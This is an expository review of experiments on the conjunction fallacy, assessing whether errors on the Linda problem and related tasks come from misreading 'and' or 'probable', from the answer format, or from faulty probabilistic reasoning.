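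For another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman used a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R). Students chose one of three colour sequences and won $25 if it appeared on consecutive rolls at any point in a series of 20:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra G at the beginning, so it can't appear without the first appearing too. But it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence, as did 62% of those who made a hypothetical choice. Only 2% chose the third.

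The first sequence appears in about one series out of eight and the second in about one out of twelve. For students who played for money, choosing the second therefore reduced their expected winnings by about a dollar. That is not a strong incentive, but the prize was large enough to give them some reason to think about how to win it.

The misunderstanding hypothesis explains little of this result. The options contain no "and", the problem does not use the word "probable", and participants are given no sketch that they might think they should use. Reading "RGRRR" as "RGRRR without a green before it" would be very odd. When Tversky and Kahneman replaced the second sequence with RGRRRG, which begins with the same five colours as the first, 63% of a new group still preferred the longer one.

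The experiment is a less reliable guide to the Linda problem, in which the overlap is easier to see. In informal interviews, only a few participants seemed to have noticed that one sequence contained the other. Another 88 students read one argument that explained this and another based on the proportions of red and green, and 76% accepted the correct one. Only 35% had preferred the correct argument about Linda. People who bet on the wrong sequence had probably missed the overlap and would have been persuaded by it, whereas many people seem unpersuaded by the corresponding fact about Linda even after reading it.

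### Bets on future events

To pay out on more realistic statements, researchers need events that someone can check later. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues asked people to bet on future events, using statements that the researchers considered unambiguously conjunctive. The judge deciding each bet would see only the event the participant had chosen.

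The judge is a good way to discourage the exclusion reading, in which the contrast between the two options makes A sound like "A and not B". A judge who reads only that A will happen doesn't see that contrast, and has no reason to refuse payment if B happens too. Participants who want to win should therefore choose according to what A literally states.

About 64% of participants still made the error at least once in two problems. The average error rate per problem could have been anywhere from 32%, if nobody erred twice, to 64%, if everyone who erred did so twice. Someone who chose between two options by tossing a coin would make at least one error in two problems 75% of the time.

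Sides and colleagues found that errors were as frequent when people bet as when they answered the standard probability question. If many people had erred by taking "probable" to mean "plausible", betting should have reduced the errors. A different misunderstanding could still explain some of them, because one item joined a rise in cigarette tax to a fall in smoking, which some participants may have understood as a claim about cause and effect.

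This result seems to conflict with the fall from 85% to 56% in the Linda problem. Sides and colleagues' statements may have been clearer to begin with, leaving fewer misunderstandings for a bet to correct. Or people may give an opinion when asked about an invented character, but make a prediction when asked about a future event, even without a bet. *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* reports that most people still commit the fallacy when they bet real money, though fewer than in the original problems. Tentori's chapter attributes this decrease to betting, but the original problems also differ from the bets on future events in their wording and subject matter.

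Bonini and colleagues gave people seven euros to divide among bets on A, A-and-B and A-and-not-B. They told people that a bet on a conjunction would win only if both events happened. They included A-and-not-B so that people wouldn't read A as excluding B. Since A wins whenever either conjunction does, the best plan is to put all the money on A. The table compares this plan with one way of dividing the money, assuming that each euro on a winning bet earns the same amount.

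| What happens | Winning euros if all seven are on A | Winning euros with 3 on A, 3 on A-and-B and 1 on A-and-not-B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 7 | 6 |
| A happens and B does not | 7 | 4 |
| A does not happen | 0 | 0 |

On average, 78% of participants put some money on A-and-B and 73% put some on A-and-not-B. Bonini and colleagues conclude that most people do not spontaneously take the logic of conjunction into account when they judge chances.

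Hertwig and colleagues object that these percentages come from a very strict standard that counts even one euro on a conjunction as a violation. Someone who judges a conjunction more probable than A should put more money on the conjunction than on A. But the average amount on the conjunction was significantly greater in only three or four of the ten comparisons (Hertwig and colleagues give both figures). They add that reminding participants that both events had to happen may have helped them follow the rule, but that nobody can measure this effect because Bonini and colleagues did not run a version without the reminder.

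The objection is a good one, because the two percentages imply that, on average, at least 51% of participants put money on both conjunctions. They were covering themselves whether or not B happened, apparently without realising that a bet on A already did this. This mistake cost them money if A happened, but it looks more like a habit of spreading bets than a belief that a conjunction is more likely than one of its parts. Representativeness doesn't easily explain it either, since B and its opposite should not both seem representative.

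Comparing average amounts also has a weakness, because it could hide a substantial minority who put most of their money on a conjunction. The three or four comparisons that favoured a conjunction are therefore the best evidence for the usual fallacy in this experiment. Neither the exclusion reading nor confusion about the word "probable" easily explains them.

### Payment and discussion

Charness and colleagues tested whether payment and discussion would reduce errors in the two-statement Linda problem. Their 361 participants were students in Santa Barbara who were not majoring in psychology. Some worked alone, while others could talk in pairs or groups of three before each person chose an answer privately. The researchers told some participants that there was a correct answer and that anyone who chose it would receive $4. The others received $2 whatever they answered.

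| | No payment for accuracy | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% of 86 people chose the conjunction | 33% of 94 |
| In pairs | 48% of 56 | 13% of 38 |
| In groups of three | 26% of 39 | 10% of 48 |

The 25-point fall among people working alone is large, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be from about 11 to 39 points. Charness and colleagues think payment made participants put more effort into the question. If so, many unpaid participants understood the statements well enough but answered carelessly, which is a mild version of the reasoning-bias hypothesis.

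But only the paid participants were told that a correct answer existed. That alone could have changed their answers, because it corrects the impression that the experimenter wants an opinion about Linda. In the die experiment, where the prize was much larger, people playing for real money did no better than people who only imagined doing so. The tasks are very different, but this gives some reason to suspect that learning there was a correct answer mattered at least as much as the $4. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group who were told that there was a correct answer but were offered no reward for finding it.

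The fall is harder to explain with the exclusion reading. People who think that "bank teller" excludes feminists, and that Linda is probably a feminist, have no reason to switch when offered $4. They should choose the conjunction more confidently. If payment and the announcement left people's reading unchanged, the exclusion reading can explain the conjunction answers of at most about 33% of this population, and misunderstanding the goal or careless reasoning must explain the rest. A defender can reply that hearing about a correct answer makes people treat the problem as a logic puzzle and read the words more literally. That is plausible, but it means people can drop the exclusion reading quite easily.

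Discussion also helped people answer correctly. If the members of the 28 unpaid pairs had answered as they would have alone, about 14 pairs would have disagreed, with one person right and the other wrong, but only five did. Both members were right in 12 pairs, compared with about five expected by chance, and both were wrong in 11, compared with nine or ten. So when partners who would have answered differently alone came to agree, they usually settled on the correct answer.

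Groups did not quite reach the standard psychologists call "truth wins", under which everyone in a group answers correctly if any member would have done so alone. The expected error rate under this standard is the individual error rate raised to the power of the group size. For unpaid participants, this gives 34% for pairs and 20% for groups of three, but the actual rates were 48% and 26%. The lowest rate in the table, 10% for paid groups of three, is less certain than it looks, because all five errors came from two of the 16 groups.

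We can't tell from these conversations what the successful partners corrected, because the same explanation would help both someone who had misread the shorter statement and someone who had missed the overlap. Face-to-face discussion worked much better than the written arguments Tversky and Kahneman gave their students.

A change to the sketch had almost as much effect as payment. When Charness and colleagues removed the word "single" from Linda's description, the error rate among unpaid people working alone was 36% instead of 58%. With payment it was 28%, close to the 33% among people who were also paid but read the original sketch. Representativeness predicts a lower rate without the word, because being single may make Linda fit the image of a feminist better. The exclusion reading predicts this too, because people who are less sure that Linda is a feminist have less reason to prefer the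 conjunction. Such a large change suggests that neither 85% nor 33% should be treated as the natural rate of the error.

Charness and colleagues conclude that the conjunction fallacy matters little for economics, because people usually consult others and have something at stake when they make important decisions. Their results suggest that many people can avoid the error when they see the two options side by side and have a reason to look for a correct answer. But a third of the people working alone still got a simple question wrong when they would have been paid for getting it right.

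Tversky and Kahneman point out that a physician or political analyst usually concentrates on one event at a time, so having separate groups judge each statement may give a more realistic picture of ordinary reasoning than asking for a direct comparison. A reward for accuracy might have encouraged the forecasters in Istanbul to think harder about what could cause a diplomatic break. But they could not have noticed that their estimates conflicted with those for the longer scenario, because a different group judged that scenario.

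## Are the words "and" and "probable" misread instead?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tried to stop people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". Other critics blame the words "and" and "probable", which have more meanings in everyday language than in probability theory. Some people misread "and" in certain versions of the problem, but probably not in the original one. It is harder to tell whether they misread "probable", because someone who explains the word as "plausible" may be describing how they judge probability rather than what they think the word means.

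### Two other meanings of "and"

In everyday speech, "and" can add two groups together, as in the invitation to "friends and colleagues". Someone with this union reading takes "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, which is at least as many people as "bank tellers" covers, because

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

Suppose that 10 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, 60 are feminists and 6 are both. The experimenter intends the phrase to describe the 6 who are both, but under the union reading it describes the 64 who are bank tellers, feminists or both.

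People who read "and" as a union should rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" at least as high as "Linda is active in the feminist movement", because a union is at least as large as each of its parts. In the standard result, participants rank the conjunction lower. Hertwig and colleagues, who defend the union reading, accept that the original sentence does not have this ambiguity. They are concerned with two plural nouns joined by "and", as in "bank tellers and active feminists".

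When "and" joins two events, it can suggest that one causes the other, as in "Smile and the world smiles with you." People who hear a cause may then judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, which is a conditional probability. The conjunction rule puts no limit on it. If the cause makes the effect more likely, then

P(effect given cause) > P(effect).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tax on cigarettes will rise. If it does, the chance of a sharp fall in smoking is 30%, and otherwise it is 5%. The overall chance of a sharp fall is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%, and the chance of both a tax rise and a sharp fall is 6%. But someone who gives the conditional probability will answer 30%.

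### Counting women like Linda

The union reading became important because of an experiment Kahneman and Tversky published in 1996. They described 1,000 women like Linda and asked one group of students how many were bank tellers. Another group estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and their median estimate was higher. In a third group, who estimated both, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule.

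Ralph Hertwig suspected that some students had added the two groups together. He repeated the experiment in Munich, with 30 students in each condition, and tried a clearer wording, "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". On average, students estimated that 132 of the 1,000 women were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer wording, the average was only 125. Of the students who saw the wording with "and", 30% asked the experimenter whether it meant women in both groups or in either.

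Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter in what they called an adversarial collaboration, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The two men designed the experiments jointly and stated their predictions in advance, and Mellers collected the data. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed mainly about the phrase "and are", as in "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig thought this wording would prevent the union reading and so remove the effect. Kahneman expected the effect to remain because people would still picture a typical feminist bank teller.

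*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the critical descriptions. In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many were high school teachers, as a filler. The second had no fillers. The third had five, which participants ranked along with the critical description before estimating any numbers. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the second experiment with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

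| Description | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers | No fillers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58 | 48 | 48 | 58 |
| Bank tellers | 25 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Joined by "and" | 40 | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40 | 22 | 23 | 20 |

Kahneman's prediction was right in both experiments with fillers. In the first experiment, even "feminist bank tellers", which contains no "and", averaged 32, compared with 25 for "bank tellers". Hertwig's prediction was right in the second experiment, which had no fillers. There, "and are" produced no effect, while "and" still did. Neither of them had expected the fillers to matter so much.

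Hertwig proposed that fillers make people compare the groups. In the third experiment, the fillers seem to have lowered the estimate for "bank tellers" while leaving the one for "and are" almost unchanged. But this doesn't fit the first experiment, where the estimate for "bank tellers" was about the same with and without fillers, and the estimate for "and are" was nearly twice as high with them. Kahneman suggested that people read a description more carefully when it is the only one they judge, and so notice that "and are" narrows the group. He admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the results.

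In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave estimates for the filler and critical groups that added up to 100, as if every woman like Linda had to belong to one or the other. These participants were more likely to show the conjunction effect. They seem to have misunderstood the question more than the word "and". If someone divides 100 women between "high school teachers" and "feminist bank tellers", the numbers show which description fits Linda better, not how many women of each kind there are.

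The replication removes much of these experiments' support for the union reading. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that, without fillers, the conjunction effect for Linda was about equally large with both wordings. Their data were about 13 times as probable if the wordings produce the same estimates as if "and" produces higher ones. Mellers and colleagues had also asked about James, a rebellious man from an artistic family. Without fillers, the average for "Republicans and artists" was 43, nearly as high as the 45 for "artists", while "and are" produced only 20. This pattern looked very much like a union reading. In the replication, the averages were 15 for "and" and 16 for "and are", both slightly below the 18 for "Republicans".

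But even if only a minority read "and" as a union, the effect on the average could be large. If 18% of the people in the replication had given the figure for feminists (58) and everyone else the figure for bank tellers (10), the average would have been about 19, which is what Chandrashekar and colleagues found for "and". The case against the union reading therefore depends on the equal result for "and are", and on the assumption that this wording prevents the misreading. It probably does for most people, but someone could still read "How many are bank tellers and are feminists?" as a request for the total of the two groups.

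### Asking people what "and" meant

Kahneman had suggested asking people directly, by showing them two overlapping circles, one for bank tellers and one for feminists. Hertwig and colleagues did this with 119 people in Berlin. Each person estimated the size of one group among 100 women like Linda and then shaded that group on the diagram.

| Group estimated | Area shaded | Number of people | Average estimate |
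|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | | 30 | 7 |
| Feminist bank tellers | The overlap | 30 | 8 |
| Bank tellers and active feminists | The overlap | 45 | 10 |
| Bank tellers and active feminists | Both circles | 14 | 59 |

Of the 59 people who estimated "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 (24%) reported the union reading. Their high estimates raised the average for all 59 to 22 and produced a conjunction effect. The other 45 averaged 10, which was not significantly higher than the average for bank tellers.

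Each person had judged only one group, so nobody had broken the conjunction rule and needed an excuse. But people were supposed to shade the area matching their estimate, so someone who had given a high number for another reason might still have shaded a large area. The better evidence is that 27 of the 59 had asked the experimenter what "and" meant while still making their estimates.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust results that depend on the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists", including those of Kahneman and Tversky in 1996. It is much weaker evidence about the 85% who chose the conjunction in the original problem, which was worded differently.

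Tentori and Crupi argue more broadly that even if "and" doesn't always have its logical meaning, this does not show that the usual answers are reasonable inferences about language. They also question whether the Berlin evidence is relevant to that claim. They ran two new experiments with the same procedure for checking how people understood "and", and the results contradicted those of Hertwig and colleagues. The chapter *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* reports that most people still commit the fallacy when researchers use diagrams to check for a misreading, and that training people to distinguish true conjunctions from other uses of "and" did not remove the error.

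Similar errors occur when there is no "and" to misread. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) found them when people compared a category with a broader one that contains it, such as literature and the humanities. Someone who thinks a shy, bookish student is more likely to be studying literature than a humanities subject makes the same mistake as in the Linda problem. The union reading can't explain this, but the exclusion reading still could, because a person choosing between "literature" and "humanities" might take the second to mean the other humanities.

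### Taxes and smoking

In their experiments with bets, Sides and colleagues avoided the union reading by using "and" to join complete statements. Nobody is likely to think that "the tax will rise and smoking will fall" means that only one of these things will happen. But the researchers deliberately chose pairs in which one event would make the other more likely, which invites the causal reading.

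Hertwig and colleagues tested this with a German version of the cigarette problem. They asked 80 students which was more probable: that smoking among German adolescents would fall by at least 15% by a certain date, or that the tobacco tax would rise by five cents per cigarette and smoking would fall by that amount. Of the 80 students, 64 (80%) chose the longer statement.

The students then imagined reading the longer statement in a newspaper and repeating it to colleagues. They ranked four versions by how well each matched their understanding of it. One kept the original "and", two replaced it with "and then" or "and therefore", and the fourth explicitly made the tax rise the cause. Of the 64 students who had chosen the longer statement, 35 (55%) preferred one of the three versions that added a time order or a cause.

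| Preferred version | Chose the longer statement | Chose the shorter statement | Share choosing the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original "and" | 29 | 14 | 67% |
| A time order or a cause | 35 | 2 | 95% |

How students read "and" was clearly related to their choice. Another 50 students ranked the four versions without judging probability, and 54% of them also preferred a version that expressed a time order or a cause, so people don't produce these readings only to defend an answer. But two thirds of the students who preferred the original "and" also chose the longer statement. If all the students had made the error at that rate, the share making it would have fallen only from 80% to 67%.

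The argument also has a gap. "The tax rises and therefore smoking falls" is true only if smoking falls, so it can't be more probable than a fall in smoking. A causal claim is harder to satisfy than a plain conjunction, because it requires both events to happen and one to cause the other. In the earlier example, its probability would be at most 6%. The longer statement is the right choice only if people hear it as "if the tax rises, smoking will fall", which doesn't require the tax to rise, but none of the four versions was worded that way.

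Hertwig and colleagues suggest that when "and" joins a cause to its effect, people judge the probability of the effect given the cause. They asked 49 students to judge the statement with "and", and another 49 to judge the effect assuming that the tax would rise. The average probabilities were 26% and 27%. In a second problem, about whether people's teeth would reveal their social status if public health insurance stopped covering dental treatment, both averages were between 59% and 60%. The two groups' individual answers were also spread similarly.

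This is good evidence that many people judge a causal conjunction as they would judge a conditional, but it doesn't show why. They may misunderstand the sentence, or they may understand it but forget to allow for the chance that the tax won't rise, which is how Tversky and Kahneman explained the forecasts about Poland. It is also possible that the students made no mistake, because the two probabilities would be nearly equal if they thought the tax rise was almost certain.

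Tentori, Bonini and Osherson had already argued that using a conditional probability in this way "merely indicates the reasoner's path to fallacy". Hertwig and colleagues disagree because they think that a causal reading is reasonable and that experimenters are responsible for being clear. They accept that some of the 29 students who preferred the original "and" may have made a genuine error, but conclude that earlier studies overestimated how common such errors are.

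Experimenters can fairly be blamed for a misleading sentence, but it excuses participants' answers only if they thought they were being asked a conditional question. That is less plausible when people are betting, as some of Sides and colleagues' participants were, because a bet on "if the tax rises, smoking will fall" doesn't specify who wins if the tax stays the same.

### What people take "probable" to mean

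"Probable" appears in the original Linda problem, so misreading it could affect the classic result. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most participants misread it. Dictionaries define "probability" partly as the appearance of truth in the light of present evidence, and one thesaurus connects "probable" with "plausible", "believable" and "conceivable". The German word their participants saw, *wahrscheinlich*, comes from a Latin word that combines "true" and "similar".

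Like the exclusion reading, their explanation starts from the assumption that the sketch must matter. The sketch is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning but essential if the word means "plausible", so a cooperative reader will tend to choose "plausible".

To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then imagined explaining the problem to someone who was still learning German and didn't know the word for "probability". Only seven of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Twelve of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase, while two of the three who had obeyed it gave at least one.

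With only three students in the second group, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The paraphrases are also hard to interpret. Someone who understands "Which is more probable?" might still explain it to a learner with a simpler word such as "possible", which Hertwig and Gigerenzer count as non-mathematical. And a student who judges probability by how well a description fits may describe probability in those terms. The paraphrase would then show how the student reached an answer, which is what Tversky and Kahneman were trying to explain.

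Hertwig and Gigerenzer's more distinctive prediction was that participants would be more likely to choose the mathematical meaning of "probability" and obey the conjunction rule if they were first asked how typical a bank teller Linda is. That question would already give the sketch a purpose, so participants would no longer need a meaning of "probability" that makes it relevant. It would also be odd for the experimenter to ask for much the same judgement twice.

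Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that people obey the conjunction rule more often in contexts that encourage the mathematical meaning of "probable". Representativeness explains this result less easily than it explains the paraphrases, because thinking about how typical Linda is should make resemblance more prominent. However, separating the question of typicality from the question of probability may also help someone who had understood "probable" all along but had carelessly answered the easier question instead.

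Klaus Fiedler made a related argument in 1988, that asking "how many" people fit a description leaves less room for other interpretations than asking what is "probable". Marshall and Meins cite an error rate of 22% from his study when participants judged numbers of people. This fits his argument, but asking for numbers changes more about the question than the word "probable".

Asking people to bet removes the word "probable" from the question but leaves "and". This reduced errors about Linda but not about future events. Misreading "probable" may therefore have contributed to the original result, but it can't explain why so many people still prefer the conjunction when the word is missing.

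### Shapes, poker chips and teddy bears

Researchers can avoid many of these ambiguities by replacing the story with something people can see or count. In *The conjunction fallacy in perception* (Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger, 2026), 41 people learned rules about abstract visual features from a continuous stream of images and then judged the probability of single features and combinations. They learned which features were typical but rarely made conjunction errors, and changing how typical a feature was had no significant effect on the error rate.

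In a second experiment, 56 people judged combinations of colour, shape and pattern by ranking them or using a slider. They made errors about as often as in the original problems only when they had to rank several statements at once or remember their earlier estimates. They made fewer errors when they judged one conjunction and one of its parts.

The low error rates suggest that a story like Linda's contributes to the errors, as the misunderstanding hypothesis predicts. But participants had also seen how often the features occurred, which may have helped them as much as the lack of a story did. Language is a less plausible explanation for the errors that returned with harder comparisons, because a longer list doesn't change what "and" means. Molnár and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the demands of the task, and less to representativeness.

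Marshall and Meins gave adults the exact odds in their poker-chip game, in which a team of two wins only if both members draw the right colour. The table shows all four versions of the game and the range of error rates across three samples of students.

| Single player's chance | Chances of the two team members | Chance that both succeed | Adults who favoured the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% and 25% | 19% | 20–31% |
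| 75% | 75% and 75% | 56% | 27–42% |
| 25% | 25% and 25% | 6% | 31–43% |
| 25% | 25% and 75% | 19% | 55–72% |

The exclusion reading cannot apply here, because the single player is not on the team. The game also has no character to describe. The union reading is still possible, since someone who misses the rule may think that the team needs only one successful draw. But the team would then be the better choice in all four versions, so this misreading should produce similar error rates in each. Unless people misread the rules more often in some versions than in others, it can explain no more than the lowest rates, which are between 20% and 31%.

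That leaves many errors in the last version that probably come from reasoning, but they may not all come from attraction to the one good chance. The error rate also rises as the gap between the two sides narrows, from 56 points in the first version to 19 in the next two and 6 in the last. People who are unsure how to combine two chances will make more mistakes when the answer is close. Pure guessing would produce errors half the time, and only the 72% in one sample was clearly higher than that.

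Children tend to read less into "and" than adults do. Hertwig and colleagues cite studies of sentences such as "Laurent went to the hospital and broke his ankle", in which children were less likely than adults to infer that the events happened in that order. If such inferences cause adults' errors, we might expect young children to make fewer.

Marshall and Meins (2024), in *Probability errors in children's judgements about the likelihood of social characteristics*, told 58 children aged four and five about a teacher who draws pupils' names from a hat and asks them to tell the class about themselves. For example, the children decided whether Chloe would say that her favourite colour is pink, or that it is pink and she likes vegetables. Depending on the character, between 43% and 59% of the children chose the conjunction, which is what guessing would produce.

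Another 71 children of the same age rated each statement on a scale of sad to happy faces. Between 56% and 66% rated the conjunction above at least one of its parts, and Marshall and Meins report that this was above chance for three of the four characters. They treat chance as 50%, but a child who rated all three statements at random would put the conjunction above at least one part about two thirds of the time, or slightly less often if some ratings were tied. The error rate alone is therefore not evidence of a fallacy. The ratings were not completely random, though, since on average the children placed the conjunction between its likely and unlikely parts.

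In a third study, 148 children and 130 adults rated such statements before and after learning more about the characters. The children judged characters who were schoolchildren, while the adults judged Linda and similar characters.

| Age | Errors before the description | Errors after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 42–48% | 41–51% |
| 7–9 | 59–83% | 74–89% |
| 10–11 | 58–67% | 76–94% |
| Adults | 13–21% | 40–49% |

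The description had no clear effect on the youngest children, but it led to more errors among those aged 10 and 11, as it did among adults. Marshall and Meins think that children learn to use stereotypes as they grow up, which fits representativeness. But children also get better at working out what speakers mean, so misreading could become more common with age too. The task encourages the exclusion reading, because it is about what a pupil will tell the class. If Chloe says only that she likes pink, she hasn't mentioned vegetables, so a child could reasonably treat the two options as different things she might say.

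Among children aged four and five, errors were unrelated to verbal ability or to understanding other people's beliefs. Both skills should help a child work out what a speaker means, so this counts slightly against the idea that implicature causes the errors. The evidence is weaker because the answers of children this age were close to chance.

Marshall and Meins also adapted the poker game for children, with blindfolded teddy bears drawing coloured bricks from boxes. The children counted the bricks themselves and had to pass practice trials on the rules, so they had little to misread. Between 36% and 61% chose the team of two bears, and no age group did significantly better or worse than guessing, whatever the odds. Up to the age of 11, the children seemed unable to compare the chances, so their wrong answers can't show that they prefer conjunctions. But among the 33 children aged 10 and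 11, those who made more errors with the bears also tended to make more errors about people (a correlation of 0.45). The group was small, but the link suggests that some of their errors about people came from difficulty with probability and not just from the wording.

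## Why do errors fall when people estimate numbers instead of choosing or ranking?

People make the conjunction error less often when they write down how many women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that most supposed errors about probability, including this one, disappear once researchers respect distinctions such as that between a single case and a relative frequency. But a "How many" question usually asks about frequencies instead of probabilities and also asks for numbers instead of a choice or a ranking. Studies that separate these changes suggest that asking for numbers matters at least as much as asking about frequencies.

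### Separating the two changes

In Klaus Fiedler's 1988 experiments, one group ranked statements about Linda by probability, and another estimated how many of 100 women like her each statement applied to. Across seven problems of this kind, the error rate was 73% in the first group and 23% in the second. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found even lower rates. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists, and how many "are bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". None of the 20 students in Munich broke the conjunction rule, and only three of the 23 in Salzburg did.

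Ralph Hertwig and Valerie Chase tested the effect of answer format alone in *Many Reasons or Just One* (1998). They always asked about probability, but had some of their 460 participants rank the statements and others estimate a number for each. Errors were 30 percentage points less common among those who estimated.

Other researchers made the same comparison with frequencies. In 1995, Hertwig asked people to rank groups of women by size, and 21 of 25 (84%) broke the rule. When people estimated the sizes, only three of 23 (13%) did. (These are probably the same 23 people as in Salzburg.) Hertwig and colleagues later acknowledged that part of this gap may come from the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" in the ranking task, which people can easily read as the union of the two groups. Sloman, Over and colleagues (2003), in *Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, avoided this problem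 by joining the descriptions with "who". They found error rates of 70% for ranking and 33% for estimating. Because their wording was clearer, this 37-point gap is a better guide to the effect of estimating than Hertwig's 71-point gap.

Neace and colleagues tested three versions that all mentioned 100 women like Linda. In their first experiment, 88% of students made the error when ranking probabilities, 56% when estimating probabilities and 57% when estimating numbers of women. In their second experiment, the rates were 82%, 71% and 33%. The table gives the range of error rates in these studies, except Fiedler's. It also includes three more of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's results.

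| | Ranking | Estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Question about probability | 82–88% | 56–71% |
| Question about frequency | 70–84% | 0–57% |

Most people still made the error when the experiment included only one of the changes. Error rates fell below one half only when people estimated frequencies, and even then not always.

People who rank groups of women by size usually still get the answer wrong, even though they are not judging a single case and do not have to interpret "probable". This is a problem for the view that the errors come from either of those features. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about half of the difference between ranking probabilities and estimating frequencies to the form of the answer, and the rest to the clearer meaning of "frequency". By their figures, about half of people should make the error when ranking frequencies, which is well below the observed rates of 70%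 and 84%.

Switching to frequencies has an inconsistent effect among people who estimate. Neace and colleagues found no benefit in one experiment and a large one in the next, when students filled in blanks such as "___ out of ___ are bank tellers". The blanks may have helped, but Fiedler's participants made the error only 22% of the time on the Linda problem without them. Wedell and Moro found that the form of the answer affected errors but the switch to frequencies did not.

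### Does ranking force a choice or suggest separate groups?

Sloman and colleagues suggest that people make more errors when ranking because they can't record a tie. A participant who thinks nearly every bank teller like Linda is a feminist will consider "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" about equally probable. This person can give both statements the same estimate, which the conjunction rule allows, but must rank one of them first and may pick the conjunction.

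For ties to explain the whole fall from 70% to 33%, at least 37% of participants would have to consider the statements equal, and all of them would have to put the conjunction first. If they broke ties at random, 74% would have to consider the statements equal. Results from Tversky and Kahneman's 1-to-9 rating scale suggest that ties are less common than this. Students could give both statements the same rating, but 82% rated the conjunction higher.

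Hertwig and colleagues' version of the Scandinavia problem gives similar evidence. In the original, participants chose which of three groups they thought was largest, and 46% chose people with blond hair and blue eyes. Hertwig and colleagues instead asked 76 German speakers at a summer camp in Sweden to estimate how many of 100 Scandinavians belonged to each group, and how many had blue eyes.

| Group | Average estimate |
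|---|---|
| Blond hair | 56 |
| Blue eyes | 48 |
| Blond hair and blue eyes | 40 |
| Blond hair and not blue eyes | 30 |

Only 13 of the 76 people (17%) broke the conjunction rule in their estimates for "blond hair and blue eyes". Nine gave the combination a larger number than one of its parts, and four gave it a larger number than both. The other 63 gave each part a larger number than the combination. If people in the original experiment had similar beliefs, few of them thought the groups they were choosing between were equal in size.

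Hertwig and colleagues compare their 17% with the 61% who chose either of the two combinations in the original problem. But the 17% doesn't count people who gave too large a number for "blond hair and not blue eyes", so it is fairer to compare it with the 46% who chose the other combination. The samples also differed, since about two thirds of the people at the camp were professionals with degrees. Even so, the fall is at least 29 points.

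Hertwig's 1995 explanation is that people assume the groups in a ranking don't overlap, so they take "bank tellers" to mean bank tellers who aren't feminists. This is the exclusion reading again, but here it comes from the instruction to rank as well as the contrast between the statements.

People do not always make this assumption. Someone asked to rank London, England and the United Kingdom by population will put the United Kingdom first, without subtracting England from it. The overlap is obvious here, and people may make the assumption only when they overlook the overlap. If so, Hertwig's explanation depends partly on the failure that the nested-sets hypothesis describes.

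Hertwig's explanation is harder to reconcile with the results from other response modes. Most people made the error both when they rated two statements from 1 to 9 and when they estimated a probability for each, though neither task involves ranking. The instruction to rank may add to the errors, but it isn't needed to produce them.

### Seeing one group inside the other

Numbers may also help people notice that one group lies inside the other. Someone who has written that 20 of 100 women are bank tellers can see that the feminist bank tellers must come from those 20, whereas ranking "bank teller" third sets no such limit.

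In Tversky and Kahneman's survey problem about heart attacks, participants made far fewer errors when they estimated counts out of 100 men (25%) than when they estimated percentages. Both tasks asked for numbers, and neither used the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer count "percentage" as a mathematical meaning of "probability", so a misreading of "probable" can't explain why percentages produced more errors. Imagining 100 separate men may make it easier to see that some belong to both groups.

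If frequency questions help because people see the overlap, hiding it should remove the benefit. Sloman and colleagues put seven filler statements between the conjunction and its parts and found no significant difference between frequency and probability questions, even though the fillers did not change what "how many" means. The benefit should also shrink when each person judges only one group, because there is no overlap to notice. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a conjunction effect with frequencies when different people gave each estimate.

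Hertwig and Gigerenzer reject this explanation based on three further versions of the Linda problem, each tested on 24 or 25 students. In the first, they described a single woman, Linda, and asked about 200 women who fitted her description. In the second, they also left out the number 200. If people had needed these cues to see the overlap, error rates should have risen again, but they were only 20% and 16%. In the third, they restored both cues but asked for the probability that Linda, picked at random from the 200 women, belonged to each group, and the error rate was 67%.

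The contrast between 67% and the rates of 20% or less is some of the best evidence that asking about frequency matters when people estimate. It is less clear that the meaning of the word "probability" explains the difference. Even without the number 200, students answering the frequency question had to fill in "__ of __", so they had to imagine a group of women and count part of it. In the probability version, they read about 200 women but could answer by thinking only of Linda.

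People can also obey the conjunction rule without picturing the groups accurately. In the Scandinavia problem, the estimates for the two combinations should add up to the estimate for blond hair, but on average they added up to 70, compared with 56 for blond hair. Most people at the camp kept "blond hair and blue eyes" below "blond hair", but they had not worked out one number from the others.

### Different ways of reaching an answer

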